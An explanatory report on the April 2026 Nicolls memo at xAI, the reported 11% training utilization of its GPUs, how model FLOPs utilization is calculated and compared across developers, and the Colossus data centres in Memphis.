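# The April 2026 Nicolls memo and xAI's low training efficiency

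## What the memo said and what is known about it

In early April 2026 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sent staff a memo reorganising the company's engineers. Nicolls wrote that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its computers was "embarrassingly low". The company planned to improve that performance significantly within two months. Within weeks a second news outlet reported a figure for this performance, saying that xAI was getting about 11% of the arithmetic its chips could in theory deliver.

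No outlet has published the whole memo. Its contents reached the public through Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, whose reporter viewed the text, quoted a few words of it and paraphrased the rest. A spokesperson for xAI did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. (Some reports spell the author's name Nicholls.)

### xAI and its new president

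xAI was not yet three years old when Nicolls wrote. Musk founded it in July 2023, and its main product is Grok, a large language model, meaning a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to write and answer questions. To train Grok, xAI assembled a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus, and brought it online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune at the time.

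SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026). The merged company was worth $1.25 trillion, according to The Star's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI's holding company, which also owned the social network X, carried billions of dollars of debt and brought in little revenue compared with SpaceX. SpaceX was also preparing its first public share sale, and Business Insider cited reports that the listing could value it at more than $2 trillion. Nicolls was therefore describing a weakness in a business that SpaceX would soon have to present to investors.

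The business later became SpaceXAI, after the merger. In October 2026 Musk said that it would be renamed SpaceXSI, but he set no date. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, traced the change to President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence".

Nicolls came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which he ran as senior vice president. Business Insider learned of his new title at xAI from a person with knowledge of the change, and an organisation chart in *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), last updated on 7 May, also shows him in charge of the company. He took over during an upheaval. In March Musk had written on X that xAI "was not built right first time around", and Fortune (2026) reported the remark alongside the departure of most of the company's co-founders. An incoming manager has little reason to defend the earlier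 work and some reason to describe the starting point as poor, which makes it more important to know what measurement, if any, Nicolls based the word "embarrassingly" on.

### Training and inference

The complaint was about training, one of the two main uses of an AI company's chips. The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which perform many arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia makes nearly all the GPUs xAI uses.

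A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training finds good values for them. A training run is one continuous job on thousands of GPUs. Each GPU, or small group of GPUs, processes its own portion of a batch of data, compares the model's predictions with the correct answers, and calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The GPUs then combine their results over a network into a single update and start on the next batch. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, and usually no GPU can start the next cycle until all the others have finished the current one.

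In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns general patterns by predicting large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then adapts the model to uses such as conversation or writing code. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and the parameters are updated to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A reinforcement learning job therefore spends part of its time generating text, which uses a GPU differently from calculating updates.

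Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that inference does not need the tight synchronisation that training does. One group of GPUs can answer one person's question without waiting for a group that is answering somebody else's. In *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, described training as "bursty" because researchers start a job that uses many GPUs heavily, then use far fewer while they study the results and decide what to try next. Developers can run finished models more predictably. A company could therefore serve its users efficiently and still train inefficiently. In the published quotations, Nicolls does not criticise how xAI ran Grok for its users.

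### The appointments that bore on computing

Nicolls divided the work that determines training performance among several people. Daniel Dueri, a director of software engineering at SpaceX, took over compute infrastructure, and Jake Palmer took physical infrastructure. Business Insider does not define either role, but in most AI companies compute infrastructure covers the servers, the network between them and the software that assigns jobs to machines, while physical infrastructure covers buildings, electricity and cooling.

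On the model side, Devendra Chaplot became head of pre-training. Chaplot had joined xAI only the month before and had previously worked at Facebook and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Aman Madaan took charge of what Business Insider calls "model factory and tooling", which includes the infrastructure, data pipelines and training workflows that engineers use to develop models. Aditya Gupta took charge of post-training and reinforcement learning. Matt Monson, the director of Starlink software, also became head of data at xAI. Nicolls made these changes effective immediately, along with others in products and in Grok's coding, image and video models.

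SpaceX people took over the machines and the data, while AI researchers kept control of the training itself. Business Insider introduces the "embarrassingly low" remark with the words "On the compute team", which suggests that Nicolls was addressing Dueri's group and expected it to deliver the two-month improvement. Dueri's group could hardly have done so alone. A compute team can repair a slow network or replace failing servers, but the people who build the model usually decide how to split it among thousands of GPUs and how large each batch should be, and those decisions strongly affect how much arithmetic the chips perform.

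### Where the 11% comes from

Business Insider printed no percentage or GPU count. Palazzolo reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been around 11% "in recent weeks". MFU is roughly the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into training a model. The Information had published the 11% figure by 1 May, the date on a short digest of her article, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026).

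Palazzolo attributed the 11% to one unnamed person "who saw the data in an internal memo", and added that Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier. She did not write that she had seen the memo herself. The best-known number in the affair therefore rests on one person's account. Business Insider, the one news organisation known to have viewed the memo, did not print the number.

There are still good reasons to take it seriously. Palazzolo identified her source's memo as the one Business Insider had described, and the two accounts are consistent. A researcher at a rival company told her that 11% was "appallingly low", which is close to Nicolls's own judgement. A new president would be unlikely to use such strong words about a figure that was normal for the industry. The number surprised the researcher because xAI had a reputation for setting up its GPUs as Nvidia recommends.

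It is uncertain what the 11% covers. Business Insider's paraphrase uses the phrase "training performance", which has no standard definition. It could refer to the speed of one large run, the time runs lose to breakdowns, or the useful work xAI gets from all its training machines combined. MFU is a narrower term, but people calculate it in more than one way. Palazzolo's account also does not identify the training run, the data centre or the exact weeks behind the figure. No outlet has printed a passage from the memo in which Nicolls describes the 11% as "embarrassingly low". The connection is likely, but it comes from combining two news reports.

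### The 50% target and the 550,000 GPUs

Many later articles say that xAI aimed to raise its utilization to 50%. Neither Business Insider's report nor the passage where Palazzolo gives the 11% figure contains such a target. The digest of 1 May doesn't include one either, although it mentions network delays and teams rerunning finished tests to improve their usage figures. A digest that short could have left a target out, so the omission is only weak evidence.

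The earliest traceable version of the 50% target is in Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, on the hardware news site Wccftech. Mujtaba wrote that xAI planned to address its low GPU utilization "with a target of 50%" and that there was no estimated timeframe. The article credits The Information with the report of low utilization but gives no source for the target. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization*, on an AI news platform, also gives the 50% target without a timetable.

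By 7 May, the 50% target was being attributed to Nicolls and had a deadline. *xAI's Colossus 1 supercomputer was only running at 11% utilization* (King of Computer Media, 2026; updated in August) says that Nicolls admits to the 11% in the memo, calls it "embarrassingly low" and tells the team to reach 50% "within the next few months". The page credits all of this to The Information, but it looks like a blend of three reports, with the quotation and two-month plan from Business Insider, the percentage from Palazzolo and the target from Wccftech. Someone at xAI may have given a journalist the 50% figure, and Musk's companies often set themselves steep goals. But the rival researcher cited by Palazzolo said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40%. Reaching 50% in a few months would have meant overtaking most of its competitors, and the claim that Nicolls set this target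 needs a better source than it has. The only goal with a known basis in the memo is a significant improvement in two months.

The count of 550,000 GPUs has a similar history. Palazzolo wrote "around 500,000". Mujtaba gave 550,000, again without a source, and no earlier report of the 11% has that number. Machine Heart then attributed it to The Information. Aggrofeed's *xAI Struggles with GPU Utilization, Operating at Just 11% Capacity* repeated the number and credited Wccftech, rather than The Information, with first reporting the low utilization.

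Mujtaba also described the 550,000 GPUs as a mixture of H100s and H200s, two Nvidia chips from the generation before the current Blackwell line. That cannot be right for the whole company, because in August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found enough cooling equipment at xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, to support about 110,000 of the newer GB200 chips, and some racks had arrived there earlier. The difference between Mujtaba's 550,000 and Palazzolo's 500,000 matters less. It does not change the 11%, but it raises a figure that many articles repeated, that xAI's fleet does the work of only 60,000 GPUs. Taking 11% of Palazzolo's count gives 55,000.

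A more consequential change came in May, when xAI agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, its first complex, to its rival Anthropic, and coverage of the lease began to treat the 11% as a measurement of that one site. King of Computer Media assigned all 550,000 GPUs to Colossus 1, but the same page gave the capacity leased to Anthropic, supposedly the entire complex, as a little over 220,000. Tom's Hardware used the lower count and attributed the 11% to the mix of three types of chip at Colossus 1, an argument it took largely from a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. Palazzolo had not tied the figure to any site. If it came partly or wholly from jobs on the newer machines at Colossus 2, the mix of chips at Colossus 1 would explain much less of it.

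## What model FLOPs utilization measures and what 11% means

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares the arithmetic that training a model requires with the arithmetic its chips could do at top speed. FLOP is short for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an account of training at the Chinese company ByteDance, calls MFU a standard measure of training efficiency. The measure dates from 2022, when Chowdhery and colleagues at Google used it in their paper on the language model PaLM. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) used their definition soon afterwards.

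### The formula

For a language model, engineers usually calculate MFU like this:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second of each GPU)

A token is a word or part of a word, and tokens per second is the rate at which the whole run processes its training data. Engineers have to measure that rate during the run, but they know everything else in the formula beforehand.

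The 6 is an estimate of the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the GPU performs two operations. It multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, because the GPU has to calculate both how the parameter should change and what error to pass back to the previous layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the 6 as 2 × 3, where the 2 is the multiplication and addition, and the 3 counts the forward pass once and the backward pass twice.

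The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The formula should use only the 37 billion, because using the total would make the score about 18 times too high.

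The formula also leaves out the arithmetic a language model does to compare each token with earlier ones in the same text, a step called attention. The amount depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. It is small in ordinary pre-training, about 2% of the total arithmetic according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but it matters more when a model trains on very long documents.

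Engineers can also miscount the operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 288 of Nvidia's own GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, apparently among the best in the company. The model shrank its data to a quarter of the original width before sending it to the experts, but the training software had counted the experts' work at full width. Pedersen and colleagues caught the mistake by reading activity counters built into the chips, which need no formula. After engineers corrected the count, the figure fell to 18%. A published MFU is accurate only if the operation count is, and nobody outside xAI has seen the count used for the 11%.

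### Why repeated work does not count

The numerator counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass need, but a GPU often performs more. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often have the GPU discard them and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. This lets a larger model fit on the chips, but the repeated arithmetic doesn't train the model any further.

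A second measure, hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), includes the repeated work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports that recomputing everything in one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model increased the layer's time from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, or by 39%. HFU would count much of that extra time as useful activity, while the same time lowers MFU, which makes MFU the better measure of how fast training is progressing. When the GPUs recomputed only the parts that take much memory and little arithmetic, the two measures were close, at 41.5% MFU and 43.7% HFU for the full model.

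Recomputation is still common in training the largest models. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that recomputing every block of layers in one of their models cut peak memory by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth. Full recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass, so the chips perform four units of work for every three that count toward MFU. At that ratio, a run with an MFU of 11% could have an HFU of nearly 15%. Recomputation could therefore explain only a few percentage points of the gap between xAI's 11% and 40%.

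### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. This example does not describe any known run at xAI.

The training requires 6 × 300 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.4 × 10²⁵, FLOP. Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the whole group has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed the run would take a little over six days. At an MFU of 40% it would take about 16 days, and at 11% about 57 days.

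| | MFU of 40% | MFU of 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 22 million | 6 million |
| Length of the run | 16 days | 57 days |
| H100s needed to finish in 16 days | 100,000 | about 364,000 |

The last row shows why utilization matters to a company with one of the world's largest collections of GPUs. At 11%, it needs more than 3.5 times as many chips as a competitor at 40% to train the same model in the same time. With the same number of chips, its researchers wait almost two months for a result the competitor gets in about two weeks.

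### Which peak to divide by

A GPU's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, because it processes shorter, less precise numbers faster. Pedersen and colleagues give the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The newer GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion, which doubles for 8-bit numbers and doubles again for 4-bit numbers.

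The score depends on which peak is used. In the example above, a run processing 6 million tokens per second scores 11% against the H100s' 16-bit peak and 5.5% against their 8-bit peak, but takes 57 days either way. The Information's account of the memo does not mention which peak xAI used. If xAI used the 8-bit peak, the runs it scored at 11% would score 22% against the 16-bit peak.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) shows how misleading this can be. It reports that Meta trained its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOP per second each, and presents this as high utilization. Meta did not name the chip. If the GPUs were H100s, that speed looks respectable as 39% of the 16-bit peak but poor as just under 20% of the 8-bit peak.

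Pedersen and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single project. They tracked a model's training on 6,144 GB200s for about 30 days. The training mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and they calculated a blended peak for that mixture. At several points the engineers switched to 16-bit arithmetic alone while looking for faults. Each GPU ran at roughly the same speed as before, but the reported MFU rose because the peak in the denominator had fallen.

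No GPU sustains even its 16-bit peak. Nvidia's figure of 989 trillion FLOP per second is based on the H100's matrix circuits running at 1,830 megahertz. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only large matrix multiplications on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, because the chip slows itself down to limit power and heat. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites an estimate that an H100 can reach at most 794.5 trillion FLOP per second on pure matrix multiplication, about 80% of the official peak. Training a model also involves moving data and exchanging results with other GPUs, so the practical maximum for training is lower still.

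### What other developers achieve

The best-known figures come from 2024 and from dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Jiang and colleagues reported an MFU of 55.2% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs from Nvidia's Ampere generation, the one before the H100. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% for a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. MFU fell to 38% when Meta trained the same model on much longer texts. Meta calculated all three figures against the 16-bit peak.

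Mixture-of-experts models generally have lower utilization. Each expert receives only a fraction of the tokens, so the GPUs carry out many small matrix multiplications, which leave part of the chip unused, instead of a few large ones. The experts also sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel across the network to reach them and the results have to travel back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that matrix multiplication takes up about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 model but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Without careful tuning, traffic between experts can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

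ByteDance reported in *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) that MFU on a mixture-of-experts model fell from 32% to 28% as it added GPUs. The year before, it had reported 55% for a dense model. The models and chips were different, so the architecture may not account for the whole gap between the dense and mixture-of-experts results.

Published results on Blackwell chips range widely. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,048 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200s, or 42% of the 16-bit peak. The same model reached 368 trillion on 1,024 H100s, or 37% of that chip's 16-bit peak. These were benchmarks in which Nvidia's engineers forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which doesn't happen automatically in real training. Tao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, reached 858 trillion with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model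 on 512 B300s, a later Blackwell chip. That is about 38% of a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion. They used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, and the result would be 19% of the 8-bit peak.

Reflection's figures are the most useful comparison for xAI because they describe a complete production run on thousands of Blackwell chips. The company trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 6,144 GB300s. MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly, but averaged 18% over all steps because the GPUs needed time to get back to full speed after each restart. Reflection used mainly 16-bit arithmetic and divided by the 16-bit peak, so the choice of peak did not lower the result.

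When Reflection trained Beam on longer texts in a later stage, MFU fell to 13.7%, and then to 7.7% with the longest texts. Part of that fall probably comes from the formula, since Reflection did not count attention, which takes up a larger share of the computation as texts get longer. Even so, a competent developer can report a figure below 11% for one stage of training.

Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU on several of Nvidia's own GPU clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, although they had figures for only about a fifth of the workloads. They say engineers consider 35% to 50% healthy. In a separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s, the average was 25%, but some of the largest jobs had much lower MFU. Nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%, and ten on 1,536 GPUs averaged 12.4%. These jobs came from a research group trying out many configurations, and developers usually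 tune a flagship model's training more carefully.

| Source | Model | Chips | MFU against the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Dense, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 55% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Dense, 405 billion parameters | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38% to 43% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, MoE | 32,000 GPUs, assumed to be H100s | 39% (calculated) |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3, MoE, benchmark | 256 GB200s | 42% (calculated) |
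| Tao and colleagues | MoE, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300s | 38% (calculated) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 608 jobs of many kinds | 8 to 5,888 H100s per job | 25% on average |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam, MoE | 6,144 GB300s | 21% steady, 18% average |

These results support the rival researcher's statement to The Information that 40% was hard to pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also advises developers to aim for more than 40%, and Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, writes that other companies get about 40% on H100s. Costello claims that software from his own company, Ceramic, gets more than 80%, but the test he cites used an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, which avoids nearly all the difficulties of a large run.

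Whether the same researcher was right to call xAI's 11% "appallingly low" depends on what the figure measures. If it is the MFU of xAI's main pre-training runs against the 16-bit peak, it is lower than any pre-training figure in the table and a little over half of what Reflection got from a difficult type of model on new chips. If xAI used the 8-bit peak, its result would be close to Reflection's, and "appallingly low" would be too harsh.

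A high MFU doesn't guarantee that a model is learning quickly, either. Costello points out that engineers can raise the score by making each batch of data larger, which makes the matrix multiplications larger and communication less frequent. But the model then gets fewer updates from the same data, and Tao and colleagues explain that beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves each update very little. Costello accuses Meta of wasting most of its computing on Llama 3 in this way, but his estimate is unreliable because he says the batches reached 64 million tokens, while Meta's report lists 16 million. Even so, a manager who sets a target for MFU should also watch how fast the model improves.

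### Idle chips and the "60,000 GPUs"

A GPU can be busy and still have a low MFU. For much of each cycle it is fetching numbers from memory, waiting for results from other GPUs or doing small operations that barely count toward MFU. It draws power throughout, and no other job can use it. All of Reflection's 6,144 GPUs were working on the same job when their MFU was 21%. Wccftech's headline that xAI was using just 11% of its GPUs suggests that the other 89% stood idle, but MFU does not measure how many GPUs are in use.

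Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics project at Nvidia that illustrates the difference. The team was training a model on 256 H100s, all of which were in use throughout. Someone had left a debugging option on, which made the machines check every exchange of data over a much slower route, so the matrix circuits sat idle for most of each step. When the team turned the option off, MFU rose to two and a half times its earlier level. MFU can therefore be low even when every GPU is in use, and the cause can be a single setting.

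Compared with a competitor at about 40% utilization, which is the fairer comparison, xAI got 11/40 of the normal output. Its fleet of about 500,000 GPUs would therefore have done the work of roughly 137,000 GPUs running at 40%. Against Nvidia's internal average of 20%, the equivalent would be 275,000. The second misreading is that xAI had the equivalent of only 60,000 GPUs, which would be true only in comparison with a company that runs its chips at 100%, and no company does.

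Even these figures assume that the 11% applied to every chip xAI owned. MFU describes training, and some of those chips were running finished models for Grok users. The calculation fairly expresses how much less xAI got from a training GPU than its rivals did, but it cannot give the size of xAI's effective fleet.

### From a single run to a whole fleet

So far MFU has described training while it is under way. A company president may care more about how much training the company gets from all the chips it has bought, and two other kinds of loss affect that. Some chips are not training anything, because they serve users, await repair or have no job. And some of the time that a run occupies its chips produces nothing lasting, because a failure stops the run and forces it to repeat work since its last saved copy. Engineers call the share of elapsed time that does produce lasting progress goodput.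 The three factors multiply:

Fleet-wide utilization = share of chips assigned to training × goodput × MFU of the runs

Google uses a product of this kind to manage its AI chips. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) divides efficiency into scheduling goodput, runtime goodput and program goodput. Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. This is stricter than counting occupied chips, because a job that needs 1,000 chips and has 999 cannot start. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it later saves. Program goodput compares the ideal running time at the chips' peak speed with the actual time, so it is closely related to MFU. Google separates the three so its engineers can see where losses arise and focus their improvements there.

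Published values for the middle factor vary. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3. Reflection's goodput was 77% over the 21.9 days of Beam's pre-training, including 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. Goodput reached 92% in the last few days, after engineers fixed the causes of many interruptions.

Reflection published enough to work out the whole product for one cluster. Its GPUs come in racks of 72, and the company assigned 64 in each rack, or 89%, to the main run, keeping the other eight for less important jobs and as replacements. Multiplying 89% by a goodput of 77% and an average MFU of 18% shows that Reflection got about 12% of what its racks could in theory deliver over the whole period, even though its training ran at 21% on a good day. A rough estimate from the model's size and the number of tokens it trained on gives a similar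 result.

That is very close to xAI's 11%, but the comparison depends on what the 11% measured. If it was a fleet-wide product, xAI was doing about as well as Reflection did with Beam. If it was the MFU of the runs alone, it excludes the losses from unassigned chips and interruptions. With Reflection's values for those two factors, xAI's fleet-wide figure would have been about 7.5%.

Very different problems can also produce the same product. A company that assigns 60% of its chips to training, with a goodput of 90% and an MFU of 20%, ends up at 11%. So does a company that assigns 95% of its chips, with the same goodput and an MFU of 13%. The first could gain most by giving more of its chips to training, while the second needs faster training software or a better network.

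For a fleet with several types of chip, the first factor should be a share of total peak speed, not of the number of chips. A GB200 has about two and a half times the 16-bit peak of an H100, so leaving 1,000 GB200s out of training removes about as much peak capacity as leaving out 2,500 H100s.

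## The data centres and chips xAI had

xAI's fleet contained several types of chip when Nicolls wrote his memo. About 450,000 GPUs were running at two complexes in the Memphis area. Colossus 1 had mostly H100s and H200s, while Colossus 2 had only Blackwell chips. The two complexes had similar numbers of GPUs, but Colossus 2 had about two thirds of the peak speed.

| Machines running in early April 2026 | GPUs | Peak speed in H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
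|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: H100, H200 and GB200 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, first cluster: GB200 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, second cluster: GB300 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 251 megawatts |
| Total | 450,000 | 832,000 | 830 megawatts |

The GPU counts for Colossus 2 come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to investors before its first public share sale. The other figures come from *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent as the peak speed of one H100 in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By that measure, a GB200 or a GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s.

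### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The first 100,000 H100s came online in 122 days, according to SpaceX, which compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison is somewhat generous to xAI, because the two years are for a new building on empty land and xAI already had the shell of a factory. But the installation was very fast. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputers, cites a statement from Nvidia that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

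In July 2024 the site had 8 megawatts of electricity, and the local substation could supply at most 50, but the first 100,000 GPUs needed about 130. Utilities had told Musk's team that a connection would take years, according to Cleanview, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) put the capacity of Colossus 1's rented turbines at about 240 megawatts. By February 2026 the site also had a third substation, which looked complete in Epoch AI's satellite images.

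xAI had doubled the number of GPUs to 200,000 by February 2025, with 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and it added 30,000 GB200s that July. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. The GB200 was a bigger change. H100s and H200s come in servers of eight, whereas xAI's GB200s came in racks of 72 that exchange data with one another much faster than they can over the main network.

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) is the best public description of the inside of Colossus 1. Supermicro, which made about half of the racks, sponsored the article, and Musk's team gave special approval for it, so it is a better guide to the machines' layout than to their performance. Each Supermicro rack holds 64 H100s in eight servers. Liquid carries heat from the chips to a cooling unit at the bottom of the rack, which passes it to the building's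 water. Fans blow air over the remaining parts, and a radiator in the rack's rear door cools that air. The cooling unit has spare pumps and power supplies, so technicians can replace a failed one without shutting down the rack.

xAI changed the site's cooling equipment while the site was in use. By September 2025 it had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's working capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then restored it in November. By February 2026 all the chillers were disconnected or removed, and there were no major changes to the site between then and June. The chiller replacement is therefore unlikely to explain low training efficiency in spring 2026.

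The network used Ethernet, the technology of ordinary office networks, at 400 gigabits per second per connection. Many supercomputers use more specialised systems such as InfiniBand. Kennedy called Ethernet a bold but sensible choice for a cluster this large, because it can grow to enormous sizes. Each of the eight GPUs in a server had its own network card, and a ninth connection linked the server's ordinary processors to a separate network. Nvidia supplied the cards, the switches and the software that steers data around congested routes. Lockwood describes the GPU network as a tree with three layers of switches.

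The first 100,000 GPUs stood in four halls of 25,000. Lockwood mentions rumours that xAI had not designed the halls to work as a single system. If that was true, xAI may have solved the problem by February 2025, when it reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", a statement Epoch AI quotes. A single job of that size would have to span several halls, but the phrase could also mean several smaller jobs that together used more than 150,000 GPUs.

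Training at this scale also puts an unusual strain on the power supply, because the GPUs calculate and wait in step, which makes the site's power use rise and fall within milliseconds. xAI's engineers found these swings hard on the equipment. To absorb the swings, they put Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers, between the power supply and the computers. Kennedy reports that this made the installation more reliable.

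### Colossus 2

xAI started Colossus 2 in March 2025, when it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis and two sites next to it. SpaceX uses the name for a group of data centres that also includes some across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi.

Most of the electricity came from Mississippi too. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in May 2025 that xAI would put no turbines for the new complex in Memphis. xAI instead bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, where Mississippi regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that seven 35-megawatt turbines were operating by September. xAI was also building power lines and a battery station to bring the electricity to Memphis. Solaris, which rented xAI its turbines, expected to have more than 1,100 megawatts running across xAI's sites by the second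 quarter of 2027.

The first Colossus 2 cluster of 110,000 GB200s took 91 days to bring online, and Epoch AI estimates that it was running by October 2025. The second, of 110,000 GB300s, took 64 days. Satellite images from 13 January 2026 showed too little finished cooling equipment to cool both clusters, but by 6 April there was enough. The 11% figure, which covers "recent weeks", may therefore include the first weeks of work on 110,000 new chips.

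Colossus 2 was still far from finished. On 6 April, one large array of coolers was working at the first building, another was about half complete, and builders were just starting on the coolers for the second building. By 15 June, Epoch AI estimated that the next phase, at least 220,000 more GB300s, was in place, raising computing power from 490 to 946 megawatts. xAI was almost doubling the computing power of Colossus 2 during the two months in which Nicolls planned to make training much more efficient.

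### Which GPU counts fit together

The counts of xAI's GPUs look contradictory mainly because they cover different sites, dates and types of chip.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | around 500,000 | xAI's whole fleet |
| Mujtaba, and articles that repeat the figure | 550,000 | the whole fleet, described as H100s and H200s |
| Ontiveros and colleagues | about 230,000 | Colossus 1, September 2025 |
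| Tom's Hardware, drawing on Mirae Asset | over 220,000 | Colossus 1, three types of chip |
| SpaceX | 320,000 | three clusters that it describes one by one |

The two counts for Colossus 1 agree with each other and with Anthropic's announcement that it was leasing over 220,000 GPUs there. About 200,000 of the site's GPUs were H100s and H200s, and about 30,000 were GB200s. SpaceX's figure of 320,000 includes the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 and the first two clusters at Colossus 2, but leaves out the 130,000 GPUs xAI later added at Colossus 1. Adding those gives the 450,000 in the first table.

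SpaceX's power figures also rule out Mujtaba's description of all 550,000 chips as H100s and H200s. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 of these, so xAI would have needed another 350,000 somewhere else. Those would have needed about 455 megawatts, at the 1.3 kilowatts per GPU implied by SpaceX's figures for the first cluster. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt for all its data centres at the end of March, and attributed the same amount to the two Colossus complexes alone, so it could not have had another large site. The chips could not have been at Colossus 2 either, because its clusters were all Blackwell chips.

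As a count of all types together, though, 550,000 is plausible. On SpaceX's power figures, the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would use about 317 megawatts of the gigawatt, close to the more than 300 that Anthropic gave for the site. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 use another 430. The remaining 250 or so could power roughly 125,000 more GB300s at 2 kilowatts each, for a total of about 575,000. Since SpaceX rounded its total power to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, the true number of GPUs could be from 550,000 to 600,000.

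The extra chips were probably the start of the next phase at Colossus 2. SpaceX's total includes installed chips that are not yet in use, and on 1 June SpaceX still described that phase as not fully operational. The Information's figure of around 500,000 is a reasonable round number for the fleet, because it falls between the 450,000 GPUs that were running and the roughly 575,000 that xAI had installed.

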